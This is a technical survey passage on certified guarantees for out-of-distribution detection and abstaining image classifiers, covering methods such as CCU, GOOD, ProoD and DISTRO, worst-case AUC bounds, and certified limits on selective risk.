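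An abstention rule can't catch these inputs, because it accepts inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence. Not all classifiers have this problem. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network gives almost uniform probabilities far from the data, because it scores an input by its closeness to stored examples and all its scores approach zero there.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel brightness has a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. It is more relevant to inputs such as the income on a loan application, which has no fixed maximum. For images, the evidence of overconfidence comes from experiments.

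Hein and colleagues' remedy is a form of adversarial training called ACET. It uses an attack to search for the most confident prediction near each of many noise images, then trains the classifier to lower that confidence. This reduced overconfidence in their tests, but it doesn't provide a certificate.

### Mixing in a uniform prediction

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, gave the first certificates of low confidence around OOD inputs. Their method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), estimates two densities. One, p_in(x), measures how common inputs like x are in the training data. The other, p_out(x), measures how common they are in a broad collection of other images. CCU then mixes the classifier's own probabilities, written cₖ(x), with a uniform prediction over the K classes:

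pₖ(x) = q(x)cₖ(x) + (1 − q(x))/K

q(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

Each density is a sum of 100 Gaussians, and training keeps every Gaussian in p_out wider than every Gaussian in p_in. Wider Gaussians decay more slowly with distance, so p_out is much larger than p_in far from all the data. This makes q(x) close to zero and the prediction nearly uniform, whatever the ReLU classifier outputs.

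The same densities give a certificate for a ball of radius R. If the centre of the ball is at distance d from the centre of a bump, every point in the ball is between d − R and d + R from the bump's centre (or between 0 and d + R if R is larger than d). These distances give an upper bound on p_in and a lower bound on p_out over the ball. With ten classes, confidence can't exceed 11% if p_in is at most 1/89 of p_out throughout the ball. The entropy is then at least 2.302 nats, compared with a maximum of 2.303.

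Meinke and Hein tested this on 200 images of random noise. Around each image, they found the largest ball in which CCU's confidence was certified to stay within 1.1 times the uniform level, then attacked other detectors inside the same ball. One of these detectors used outlier exposure, which trains a network to give nearly uniform predictions on a large collection of OOD images. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way separated unaltered noise from real photographs with an AUC of 98.8%, but the attack reduced the AUC to zero. ACET kept an AUC of 99.9% and CCU kept 100%. CCU's error rate on the photographs was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network.

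But random noise should be easy to recognize, and Gaussian bumps describe images too crudely to separate similar kinds of pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CCU's guarantees were vacuous for images altered by a fixed amount per pixel. When they attacked a CCU digit classifier with pictures of letters, its AUC fell from 92.9% to 3.1%.

### Scoring a guarantee over a test set

To compare certified detectors, researchers adapt the AUC. The ordinary AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input has higher confidence than a randomly chosen OOD input. The worst-case AUC replaces the confidence of each OOD input with the highest confidence that any allowed change could produce, and leaves the familiar inputs unaltered. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers bound it from both sides:

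- The adversarial AUC uses the highest confidence that an attack finds. The worst-case AUC can't be higher than this.
- The guaranteed AUC uses a certified upper limit on confidence. The worst-case AUC can't be lower than this.

Suppose a system gives three digits confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, and gives two letters 0.50 and 0.30. All six digit-letter pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 100%. An attack raises the letters' confidences to 0.80 and 0.50, which leaves five pairs in order and an adversarial AUC of 83%. The certified upper limits on the letters' confidences are 0.97 and 0.55, which would leave four pairs in order, so the guaranteed AUC is 67%. The worst-case AUC is between 67% and 83%. The same definitions work for entropy, with the lowest entropy in place of the highest confidence.

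### Training for the guarantee

Bitterwolf and colleagues' training method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), makes the certified limits part of the training objective. Each training step uses 128 familiar images and 128 OOD images from a collection of 50 million small photographs. The familiar images contribute the usual classification loss. For each OOD image, IBP computes D, an upper limit on the gap between any two logits over the perturbation set, and the image contributes

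ln(D²/2 + 1)

The logarithm keeps D, which can be very large early in training, from dominating the classification loss. If D reaches zero, the prediction is uniform everywhere in the set. Although GOOD's stated aim is low confidence, a small D also certifies high entropy. As calculated earlier, if ten logits never differ by more than 0.97, the entropy is at least 2.19 nats.

Some of the OOD photographs showed CIFAR-10 classes, so forcing the network to be uncertain about them also made it uncertain about genuine CIFAR-10 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore tried a variant, GOOD80, which applies the worst-case loss only to the 80% of OOD images in each training step with the lowest such loss. For the rest, it uses the loss on the unaltered image. GOOD100 applies the worst-case loss to all OOD images.

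The table shows results for three tasks. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes that don't appear in CIFAR-10.

| Task and largest change per pixel | Training | Accuracy (%) | AUC, unaltered (%) | Adversarial AUC (%) | Guaranteed AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers against CIFAR-100, 0.03 | GOOD100 | 96.3 | 99.0 | 97.7 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, 0.01 | GOOD80 | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
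| The same | GOOD100 | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
| The same | Outlier exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| Handwritten digits against letters, 0.3 | GOOD100 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 53.8 | 3.3 |

The house-number result is close to perfect, with no loss of accuracy. But photographs of digits look very different from photographs of animals and objects, so telling them apart is fairly easy.

On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, GOOD80's guaranteed AUC of 42.3% is below the 50% expected from guessing. It still proves that GOOD80 is better than outlier exposure in the worst case, because an attack reduced outlier exposure's AUC to 11.0%. GOOD100's guaranteed AUC is slightly better than guessing, but its AUC on unaltered images is only 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for an ordinary network.

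The digit classifier never trained on letters, yet its average confidence on them was only 27.1%, compared with 87.9% for a classifier trained with outlier exposure. Its guaranteed AUC of 3.3% is nearly worthless. Its adversarial AUC is 53.8%, so it is unclear how much of the weakness comes from the network and how much from the bounds. The allowed change of 0.3 per pixel was also 30 times as large as for CIFAR-10, and it can lighten a black stroke by almost a third and add grey strokes elsewhere.

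### Moving the certificate into a separate detector

IBP gives loose bounds in deep networks, so GOOD needs a fairly shallow classifier, which limits its accuracy. GOOD also has to bound the gap between every pair of classes. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, report that they never reached 25% accuracy when training GOOD on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

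Their alternative, ProoD, uses the same mixture as CCU but takes q(x) from a small neural network. This detector has five layers and a single output, the probability that the input is in-distribution. Its training uses IBP to keep that output low everywhere around each OOD image. The classifier is a separate network that can have any design and needs no certificate.

An entropy certificate follows directly from the mixture. Suppose IBP proves that the detector's output never exceeds q in the perturbation set. Because entropy is concave, the mixture has at least the weighted average of its two parts' entropies. The uniform part has entropy ln K, and the classifier's part can't have negative entropy, so

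H(x′) ≥ (1 − q) ln K

for every x′ in the set. With q = 0.2 and ten classes, this gives 1.84 nats.

The exact minimum is higher, at 2.17 nats. It occurs when the classifier puts all its probability on one class, so that the mixture gives that class 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 and each of the other nine 0.08. Meinke and colleagues state their certificate as a limit on confidence, here 0.28. Converting that limit to entropy without using the mixture guarantees only 1.36 nats, because a confidence limit alone would allow three classes to have 0.28 each.

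| Certified limit on the detector's output, q | (1 − q) ln K (nats) | From the confidence limit alone (nats) | Exact minimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.84 | 1.36 | 2.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.69 | 1.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The last row suggests that even a weak detector could be useful. A system that flags entropy above 0.5 nats would keep flagging an OOD image as long as the detector's output stayed below about 0.9. But the same minimum entropy applies to familiar images. If the detector outputs 0.8 for a genuine digit, the entropy is at least 0.87 nats however confident the classifier is, so the system flags the digit too.

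Meinke and colleagues found that the detector's output q tended to be low, because its training gives equal weight to familiar images and to the worst alterations of OOD images. To correct this, they add a constant Δ to the detector's logit, which multiplies the odds q/(1 − q) by exp(Δ). For CIFAR-10 they chose Δ = 3, a factor of about 20. If an OOD image has a certified upper limit of 0.2 on q, this shift raises the limit to 0.83 and lowers the guaranteed entropy from 2.17 to 0.75 nats.

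The table gives ProoD's results for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. The last row uses larger ImageNet photographs of nine types of animal.

| Familiar images against unfamiliar ones | Accuracy (%) | AUC, unaltered (%) | Adversarial AUC (%) | Guaranteed AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 95.0 | 89.8 | 46.8 | 46.1 |
| CIFAR-10 against house numbers | 95.0 | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |
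| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 17.4 | 17.3 |
| Animals against flowers | 97.3 | 96.9 | 58.0 | 57.5 |

On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a GOOD80 network trained on the same OOD images had a slightly better guarantee than ProoD, 47.1%, but an accuracy of only 87.4%. ProoD thus avoids most of the loss in accuracy but doesn't improve the guarantee. Actual attacks lower ProoD's AUC almost to the guaranteed value, so a more precise verifier could hardly improve the guarantee.

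A guaranteed AUC can also look more useful than it is, because it averages over all thresholds and a working system has to use one. At the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar images, ProoD's CIFAR-10 model also accepted 48.0% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images. Under attack, it accepted 99.7%, and the certificate guaranteed only that it would accept no more than 99.9%. Meinke and colleagues write that no method then available could give useful guarantees at a fixed threshold.

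ProoD also prevents the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues found far from the data. The detector's last layer multiplies ReLU outputs, which are never negative, by weights that are all negative. If at least one of those outputs keeps growing as the input moves away from the data, the detector's logit falls without limit and q(x) approaches zero. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions in which none of the outputs keeps growing and found none.

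### Two defences that failed

Meinke and colleagues also attacked published models trained with ACET and with ATOM, a method that trains on the OOD images that are hardest for a network to recognize. ATOM's developers had reported nearly perfect AUCs for both under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255. Meinke and colleagues allowed changes of only 0.01, about a third as much.

| Published model and task | AUC, unaltered (%) | Adversarial AUC (%) |
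|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 93.7 | 14.4 |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 91.2 | 80.5 |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 64.3 | 0.2 |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 79.8 | 0.2 |

The stronger attack succeeded largely because it started from many different points. Training for low confidence encourages gradient masking around OOD images, where the gradient can be exactly zero. Meinke and colleagues also started from low-contrast and randomly shifted copies of each image, and added an attack that doesn't use gradients. The one model that withstood the stronger attack scored 80.5%, which is only an upper limit on its worst-case AUC.

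### Adding a diffusion model

Randomized smoothing doesn't share IBP's trouble with deep networks. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), it normally requires a classifier trained on noisy images, but an existing classifier can be used if a denoiser is placed in front of it. In the version described in *Beyond Classification* (2025), the system adds Gaussian noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to reverse the addition of noise), and passes the result to the classifier. The smoothing certificate remains valid for the denoiser and classifier treated as one network.

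Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, built DISTRO by placing a diffusion model in front of ProoD's classifier and keeping ProoD's detector. DISTRO denoises each image in a single step, because repeated steps could replace the content of an unfamiliar image with invented content. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, the adversarial AUC averaged over several OOD collections rose from 64.2% to 83.2%. The guaranteed AUC stayed at about 59.5% because it depends only on the detector. Some of the apparent gain under attack may be due to gradient masking, since Franco and colleagues note that the randomness of the diffusion step makes standard attacks less effective.

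Franco and colleagues also report a "guaranteed" AUC of 89.0% for changes measured in ℓ₂ distance, using a new smoothing certificate. This figure doesn't fit the definition above. The certificate covers only images whose smoothed confidence is above 0.5, and they give every other image a score of zero, as though no attack could raise its confidence. This is unjustified, because the standard shift bound for smoothing allows an average confidence of 0.4 to rise to 0.60 when the input moves by half a standard deviation of the noise. The certified distance also differs from image to image and can be close to zero.

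Another of their tables lists an ATOM network with a guaranteed AUC of 97.6% and an adversarial AUC of 62.8% for the same per-pixel changes. A guaranteed AUC can't exceed an adversarial one, so at least one of those numbers is wrong.

More recent work on altered OOD images mainly tests robustness rather than certifying it. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses adversarial training and averages its results over unaltered images and five kinds of attack. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) uses smoothing but still measures robustness with attacks. In experiments, Däubener and colleagues found that letting noisy copies vote "uncertain" helped their smoothed classifier with OOD data. The certified scores of GOOD, ProoD and DISTRO date from 2020 to 2023 and are early demonstrations on small images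 rather than the current limit of what is possible.

### Which input does the certificate surround?

All these certificates cover a region around the original OOD image, but a system under attack receives only the altered one. If the certified minimum is above the system's threshold, the system flags every version in that region, so it doesn't need the original.

Now suppose the system flags entropy above 0.5 nats, a letter has a certified minimum of only 0.3, and an attacker lowers its entropy to 0.4. The system answers, just as it would for a genuine digit with an entropy of 0.4. The certificate doesn't help tell the two apart, because it was computed for the original image, which the system never received. Computing a new lower bound around the altered image doesn't help either, because neither that bound nor the genuine digit's can be above 0.4.

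A lower bound computed in advance is therefore evidence about a population of test images. If 900 of 1,000 test letters have minimums above the threshold, and future letters resemble them, then about 90% of future letters can't be altered to get past the system. But this assumes that letters arrive at random, and an attacker who can choose the starting image will choose one of the other 10%.

To protect the decision on a particular input, the system needs an upper bound on entropy around the input it receives. Suppose it answers only if every point within ε of that input has entropy below the threshold. If someone altered the input by at most ε, the original is one of those points, so its entropy is also below the threshold. A change of that size therefore cannot make the system answer when it should have flagged the original as uncertain.

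*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) offers a guarantee of this kind for attacks that change the predicted label. Its detector provably rejects every adversarial example within a stated ℓ₂ distance, but it also rejects some clean inputs. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) scores an input by the lowest confidence it can find in a search of nearby inputs, because small changes tend to lower confidence less for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. The search may miss the true minimum, so it gives no guarantee.

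An upper bound would be hard to combine with ProoD. Meinke and colleagues chose not to make the model robust around familiar images, because doing so usually lowers accuracy. As a result, many genuine inputs would fail the stricter rule. The rule would also miss an unfamiliar image that the network is confident about without any alteration.

### Can any method detect everything unfamiliar?

Each certificate described here applies to one image, and each guaranteed AUC to one collection. In experiments, GOOD's guarantees extended to collections that weren't used in its training, but there is no proof that they will extend to the next one.

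The difficulty is greatest for unfamiliar images that share features with the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that even people can't tell some handwritten letters, such as "i" and "l", from digits. Meinke and colleagues had trouble provably separating flowers from animals because some animal photographs show insects on flowers. Sometimes the aims contradict each other. If the perturbation set around an "l" contains a clear "1", a network that is confident about that "1" can't also have a certificate of high entropy for the "l".

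Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether any method can learn to detect OOD inputs in general when trained only on the familiar classes. They call the problem learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error as its training data increase, whatever the familiar and unfamiliar data are. They proved that the problem isn't learnable if the two kinds of data may overlap.

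For example, a single vertical stroke could be the digit "1" or the letter "l". The best rule accepts the stroke if users send only digits and flags it if they send only letters. The training digits are the same in both cases, so they don't determine which rule is best.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which a detector failed because familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped, even though its certificate still held. The certificate limits false alarms, which are familiar inputs flagged by mistake. The attack moved each unfamiliar input part of the way towards the most similar familiar one, as measured in the network's internal features.

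| Share of the distance moved | False alarms (%) | Unfamiliar inputs detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.25 | 4.9 | 21.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

As the certificate guaranteed, the false alarm rate never rose, but by the last row the detector missed almost all the inputs it was meant to flag.

Ruling out overlap doesn't solve the problem in general. Fang and colleagues proved that, for standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible 28-by-28 images with 256 brightness levels, a number with 1,889 digits. Even if detection is learnable in principle, it may take an unrealistic amount of data.

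Results are more hopeful for narrower problems. Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, which is consistent with GOOD's strong guarantee for house numbers against photographs of objects. They conclude that different settings need different algorithms. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard called non-uniform learnability, which allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case instead of requiring one limit for all cases.

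## What does a certificate guarantee to a classifier that may decline to answer?

A classifier that may abstain needs guarantees that few of its answers are wrong and that it answers often enough to be useful. For ordinary inputs, a labelled sample is enough to establish both. For inputs that an attacker may have altered, an engineer can get similar guarantees by counting how many test inputs have certified bounds on the right side of the threshold.

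### Choosing a threshold from data

Raising the entropy threshold makes the classifier answer more inputs, usually with more errors among them. The risk-acceptance curve shows this trade-off by plotting selective risk against acceptance rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a method for picking a point on the curve with a guarantee. The user chooses a target risk and a permitted chance of failure, δ, and the method searches a calibration sample of labelled inputs:

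1. Sort the sample by uncertainty and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the accepted inputs and the errors among them. Find the error rate b at which so few errors would have a probability of only δ/k, where k is the number of thresholds the search will try.
3. If b is below the target, try a looser threshold. Otherwise try a stricter one. Halve the range each time until one threshold remains.

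A sample of 5,000 needs 13 trials. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true selective risk is no higher than the final b. This guarantee holds for any uncertainty score, including entropy, although a poor score may give a low acceptance rate or a b above the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv used confidence as the score, and the table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on separate ImageNet test images.

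| Target risk (%) | Images answered (%) | Errors among the answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.85 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 48.78 | 4.74 |
| 10 | 65.02 | 9.88 |
| 20 | 86.77 | 19.55 |

The published risk limits look too tight. With a 1% target on CIFAR-10, the calibration figures correspond to 31 errors among 3,911 accepted images, and the reported limit is 0.99% with 99.9% confidence. The method's formula gives about 1.48%. Even for a single threshold fixed in advance, a limit of 0.99% would have a failure probability of about 12%. The method is still valid, and the error rate on the test images was 0.92%.

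The guarantee assumes that future inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration sample. An attacker breaks this assumption by altering inputs after the engineer has fixed the threshold. Suppose a system answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 8 wrong, a selective risk of 1%. It would have got 60 of the other 200 wrong. An attacker who lowers the entropy of those 60, without changing any predicted labels, raises the risk to 68 in 860, or 7.9%. If the attacker also pushes 400 correct answers above the threshold, again leaving the labels unchanged, the risk is 68 in 460, or 14.8%. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* showed that very small changes to an image can raise selective risk in this way.

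### Counting the worst case

To cover altered inputs, the engineer fixes a threshold τ and a distance ε, then runs a verifier on a labelled test set. Two counts matter:

- A is the number of test points certified to get the correct answer, with no abstention, everywhere in the perturbation set.
- V is the number of test points for which the verifier can't rule out a wrong answer that passes the threshold.

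All other points get either the correct answer or no answer, whatever the attacker does within ε. The next table sorts some invented digits for a system that abstains when its output entropy is above 0.5 nats.

| Label of the unaltered digit | Label certified constant? | Certified entropy (nats) | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 0.02 to 0.31 | A |
| Right | Yes | 0.2 to 1.4 | Neither (correct or abstains) |
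| Right | No | 0.7 to 1.9 | Neither (always abstains) |
| Right | No | 0.3 to 1.2 | V |
| Wrong | No | 0.7 to 1.9 | Neither (always abstains) |
| Wrong | Yes | 0.05 to 0.2 | V (wrong even without an attack) |

Now let the attacker alter every test point. Write w for the number of wrong answers the system gives and c for the number of correct ones. The selective risk is w/(w + c), which rises with w and falls with c. Since w can't exceed V and c can't be less than A,

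selective risk under attack ≤ V / (V + A)

The system always answers points whose upper entropy bound is at or below τ, so the acceptance rate is at least the share of such points. These points include all of A and possibly some of V.

With 1,000 test points, A = 700 and V = 40, the selective risk is at most 40/740, or 5.4%, and the system answers at least 70% of inputs. The risk reaches 5.4% only if the attacker gets all 40 wrong answers accepted and forces the system to abstain on the other 260 points. If the system still answered 200 of those 260 correctly, the risk would be 40/940, or 4.3%.

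When the threshold is below ln 2 (0.693 nats), the engineer can find A without a separate label certificate. As explained earlier, an upper entropy bound below ln 2 proves that the label is constant, so the engineer only needs to check that the classifier labels the unaltered input correctly.

The same count covers unfamiliar inputs, such as letters shown to a digit classifier. Any answer to a letter is wrong, so a letter belongs in V unless its lower entropy bound is above the threshold. If the test set also held 100 letters and 30 of them lacked such a bound, V would rise to 70 and the limit on the risk to 9.1%.

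### Why both entropy bounds are needed

Without upper bounds on entropy, no points can be counted in A, so A is zero and the limit on selective risk is 100% unless V is also zero.

Lower entropy bounds keep points out of V. A label certificate can also do this when the predicted label for the unaltered input is right, and so can a joint certificate, such as the larger smoothing radius of Däubener and colleagues, if the voting rule is strict enough. When that label is wrong, certifying that it stays constant makes matters worse, and usually only a lower entropy bound can help. Suppose that 110 points in the example stay out of V only because of their lower bounds. Without those bounds, V would contain 150 points, and the limit would rise from 5.4% to 150/850, or 17.6%.

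A classifier that always abstains, like the earlier one that gives every digit a probability of 0.1, passes every test based on lower bounds. V is zero, but A is also zero, so the guaranteed acceptance rate is zero and the selective risk, 0/0, is undefined. A classifier that is extremely confident about every input fails in the opposite way. It has very low upper bounds on entropy, but all its errors count toward V.

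*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) argues that software that handles security alerts needs a guaranteed rate of action alongside a limit on risk. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that Geifman and El-Yaniv's method controls only the selective risk. The paper offers a single statistical certificate for the risk, the acceptance probability and the usefulness of the deployed system.

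### From the test set to future inputs

The 5.4% limit applies only to the 1,000 test points, so the engineer has to allow for sampling error when estimating the risk on future inputs. Of the 740 points in A or V, 40 are in V, and the binomial formula that Geifman and El-Yaniv use applies directly to this proportion. The selective risk on future inputs under attack is at most 7.0% with 95% confidence, and at most 8.5% with 99.9% confidence.

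The same calculation for the acceptance rate replaces the 70% with a lower bound of about 65%, at 99.9% confidence. The chance that either of the two 99.9% statements is false is at most 0.2%. If the engineer tries ten thresholds and keeps the best, each threshold is allowed only a tenth of the permitted chance of failure, which raises the 8.5% limit to 9.2%.

Like the certificates for unfamiliar inputs, this guarantee covers an attacker who can alter inputs but not choose which ones arrive. Someone who finds a vulnerable input could submit it repeatedly, and every answer might then be wrong.

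### When human review is limited

Each abstention passes work to a reviewer. In the example, the certificate allows the system to abstain on up to 300 of every 1,000 inputs, even if it abstains on only 100 when nobody attacks. Attacks that force abstention could therefore triple the reviewers' workload without breaking the guarantee.

A higher threshold reduces this workload but admits more errors. A and V cannot decrease when the threshold rises, as in these invented figures for 1,000 inputs.

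| Entropy threshold (nats) | A | V | Limit on selective risk (%) | Most cases sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 600 | 20 | 3.2 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 700 | 40 | 5.4 | 300 |
| 1.0 | 780 | 90 | 10.3 | 220 |

A clinic that can review 250 cases per 1,000 would have to choose the last row to be sure of keeping up. It could instead choose the second row and accept that an attack might create a backlog. It can't safely clear that backlog by using the model's withheld labels, because the limit on the risk doesn't cover them.

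Better training can improve the trade-off between performance on unaltered inputs and robustness, but may not remove it. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, found that classifiers with two classes face this trade-off no matter how the designer chooses the region where the classifier abstains. Their experiments with handwritten digits showed a similar trade-off for ten classes.

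### Giving the network a class for abstaining

A network can also learn when to abstain, without an entropy threshold. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, added an extra "abstain" output to a classifier and trained it with interval bound propagation (IBP). Write z_y for the logit of the true class and z_a for the logit of the abstain class. An input is safe if, for every wrong class k and every point in the perturbation set,

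max(z_y, z_a) > zₖ

The certificate guarantees that a wrong class never has the highest logit. The true class y may beat a wrong class k at some points in the set, while the abstain class a beats it at others, so checking y and a separately may not be enough. For example, suppose z_y − zₖ equals t and z_a − zₖ equals 1 − t, where t varies between −1 and 2 over the set. Each difference is negative somewhere, but their average is always 0.5, and the larger difference is always at least as large as the average. The verifier therefore looks for weights that keep the weighted average of the two differences positive over the whole set.

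On CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues proved a robust error below 63.63% for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, with an error of 55.6% on unaltered images. For changes of up to 16/255, the robust error was below 67.92% and the error on unaltered images was 66.37%. These guarantees are better than those from ordinary IBP training, but the networks fail on more than half of unaltered images.

Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, used several abstain classes, because one may not capture every kind of altered image. An extra layer could merge them into one, but the bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) get looser with each layer. Adding classes helped only up to a point. With ten abstain classes, most altered images fell into a few of them, and the network did worse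 than one with a single abstain class. They fixed this by penalizing the network during training for leaving abstain classes unused, and report that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved by more than 5%.

Their comparison under actual attack is less clear. They report that an attack succeeded on 60.29% of images against their network and 63.63% against the earlier one. The second number equals the error limit that Sheikholeslami and colleagues had proved, so they may be comparing a measured attack success rate for their own network with a proved limit for the earlier one.

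A certificate of this kind shows that an input isn't in V, but the input may not be in A either, because the network might abstain on every altered version. To limit the selective risk, the verifier would also have to count the inputs for which the true class always beats the wrong classes and the abstain class.

### How much can the option to abstain help?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier it is to reject an altered image than to label it correctly. The theorem applies to any classifier that can reject inputs, including one that abstains when its output entropy is high. Such a classifier is robust around an input x if it labels x correctly and, for every change to x of size up to ε, either gives the correct label or rejects. Requiring the correct label on x itself excludes a classifier that rejects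 everything.

Tramèr turns any such classifier into one that never rejects and is robust to changes of up to ε/2. Suppose the new classifier receives x′, a version of x altered by at most ε/2. If the original classifier accepts x′, the new one copies its label. Otherwise, it searches all points within ε/2 of x′ for one that the original accepts, and copies that point's label. The search must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and the original accepts it. Any point it finds is within ε of x, so the original's label for it is correct.

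The same idea appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The search would take far too long on a real network, so the new classifier is of theoretical interest. But Tramèr argues that current robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of training data than by a lack of computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. If a detector seems to imply a classifier far better than any known, the detector was probably tested against weak attacks.

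Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the robustness claims for 12 implied implausibly good classifiers. One detector's claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% for changes of up to 2.9 in ℓ₂ distance. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known at the time had 30%. Another detector's claimed robustness covered changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

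The theorem also works in reverse. Suppose a classifier's label is constant within ε/2 of x, and the classifier rejects any input x′ unless the label is also constant within ε/2 of x′. If x′ is within ε of x, the midpoint between them lies in both regions, so an accepted x′ has the same label as x. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, had already used certificates this way, and noted that the rule detects every adversarial example in its range but also flags some harmless inputs.

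Certified results match the theorem closely. Tramèr compared the network of Sheikholeslami and colleagues with the best certified classifier that couldn't abstain, whose input pixels were allowed to change half as much.

| Largest change, with and without abstaining | Certified accuracy with abstaining (%) | Certified accuracy without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 and 4/255 | 37 | 39 |
| 16/255 and 8/255 | 32 | 33 |

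Allowing the classifier to abstain roughly doubled the size of change that a certificate could cover at the same accuracy. Tramèr cautions that we can infer less from the theorem about certified methods than about untested claims, because unlimited computation could certify more inputs. The definition of robustness also favors detectors because it counts every abstention on an altered input as a success, so a system that attackers can force to abstain at will could still get a perfect score.

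### The gap to ideal selection

A certificate can't make up for a poor uncertainty score. Each unaltered input belongs to its own perturbation set, so V includes every wrong answer that the system accepts without an attack, and A includes only answers that are correct without an attack. The certified limit V/(V + A) is therefore never lower than the ordinary selective risk on the same test set.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far that ordinary risk is from the best possible. An ideal score would rank every correct answer above every wrong one. With such a score, a classifier with 90% accuracy could answer 90% of inputs without error. If it answered 95%, its accuracy on those inputs would be 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. The selective-classification gap is the difference between this ideal accuracy and the actual accuracy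 at the same acceptance rate.

They attribute the gap to five sources:

- noise in the data, where even the best classifier would sometimes be wrong;
- a model that is too limited to match the best classifier;
- a score that ranks some wrong answers above correct ones;
- sampling error from a finite test set;
- other imperfections, such as poor optimization or a change in the data after training.

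Their formula for the second source needs a correction. It gives zero for a classifier that always answers "yes", even if the right answer is "no" 90% of the time. In that case, their limit on the gap is false. The limit holds if the term instead measures how much less accurate the classifier is, on the inputs it accepts, than the best possible classifier.

The third source is why rescaling a score often doesn't help. If rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, some threshold on the new scale accepts exactly the same inputs as before. Rabanser concludes that reducing this part of the gap requires a score that ranks the answers better. Rabanser and Papernot suggest using richer features of the network or combining several models.

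### Robust labels with a worse ranking

Training that makes labels harder to change can make the ranking worse. Sournac and colleagues compared seven adversarial training methods, including their own, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using two network designs, four ways of varying the training images and three random starts. They kept everything else the same. They tested each network on unaltered images, images with common corruptions and images altered by AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks designed to change the predicted label.

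The main score, AUGRC, is the share of all inputs that the system both answers and gets wrong, averaged over every acceptance rate. It depends on accuracy as well as ranking. If the error rate is e, a perfect ranking gives e²/2 and a random one gives e/2. Subtracting e²/2 from the measured score leaves the part caused by imperfect ranking, which the last column below shows. The results are for the larger network on CIFAR-10 with basic image variation and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. AUGRC values are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

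| Training method | Accuracy under attack (%) | AUGRC under attack | AUGRC with perfect ranking | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training (AT) | 51.63 | 12.32 | 11.70 | 0.62 |
| AT-AWP | 53.57 | 11.64 | 10.78 | 0.86 |
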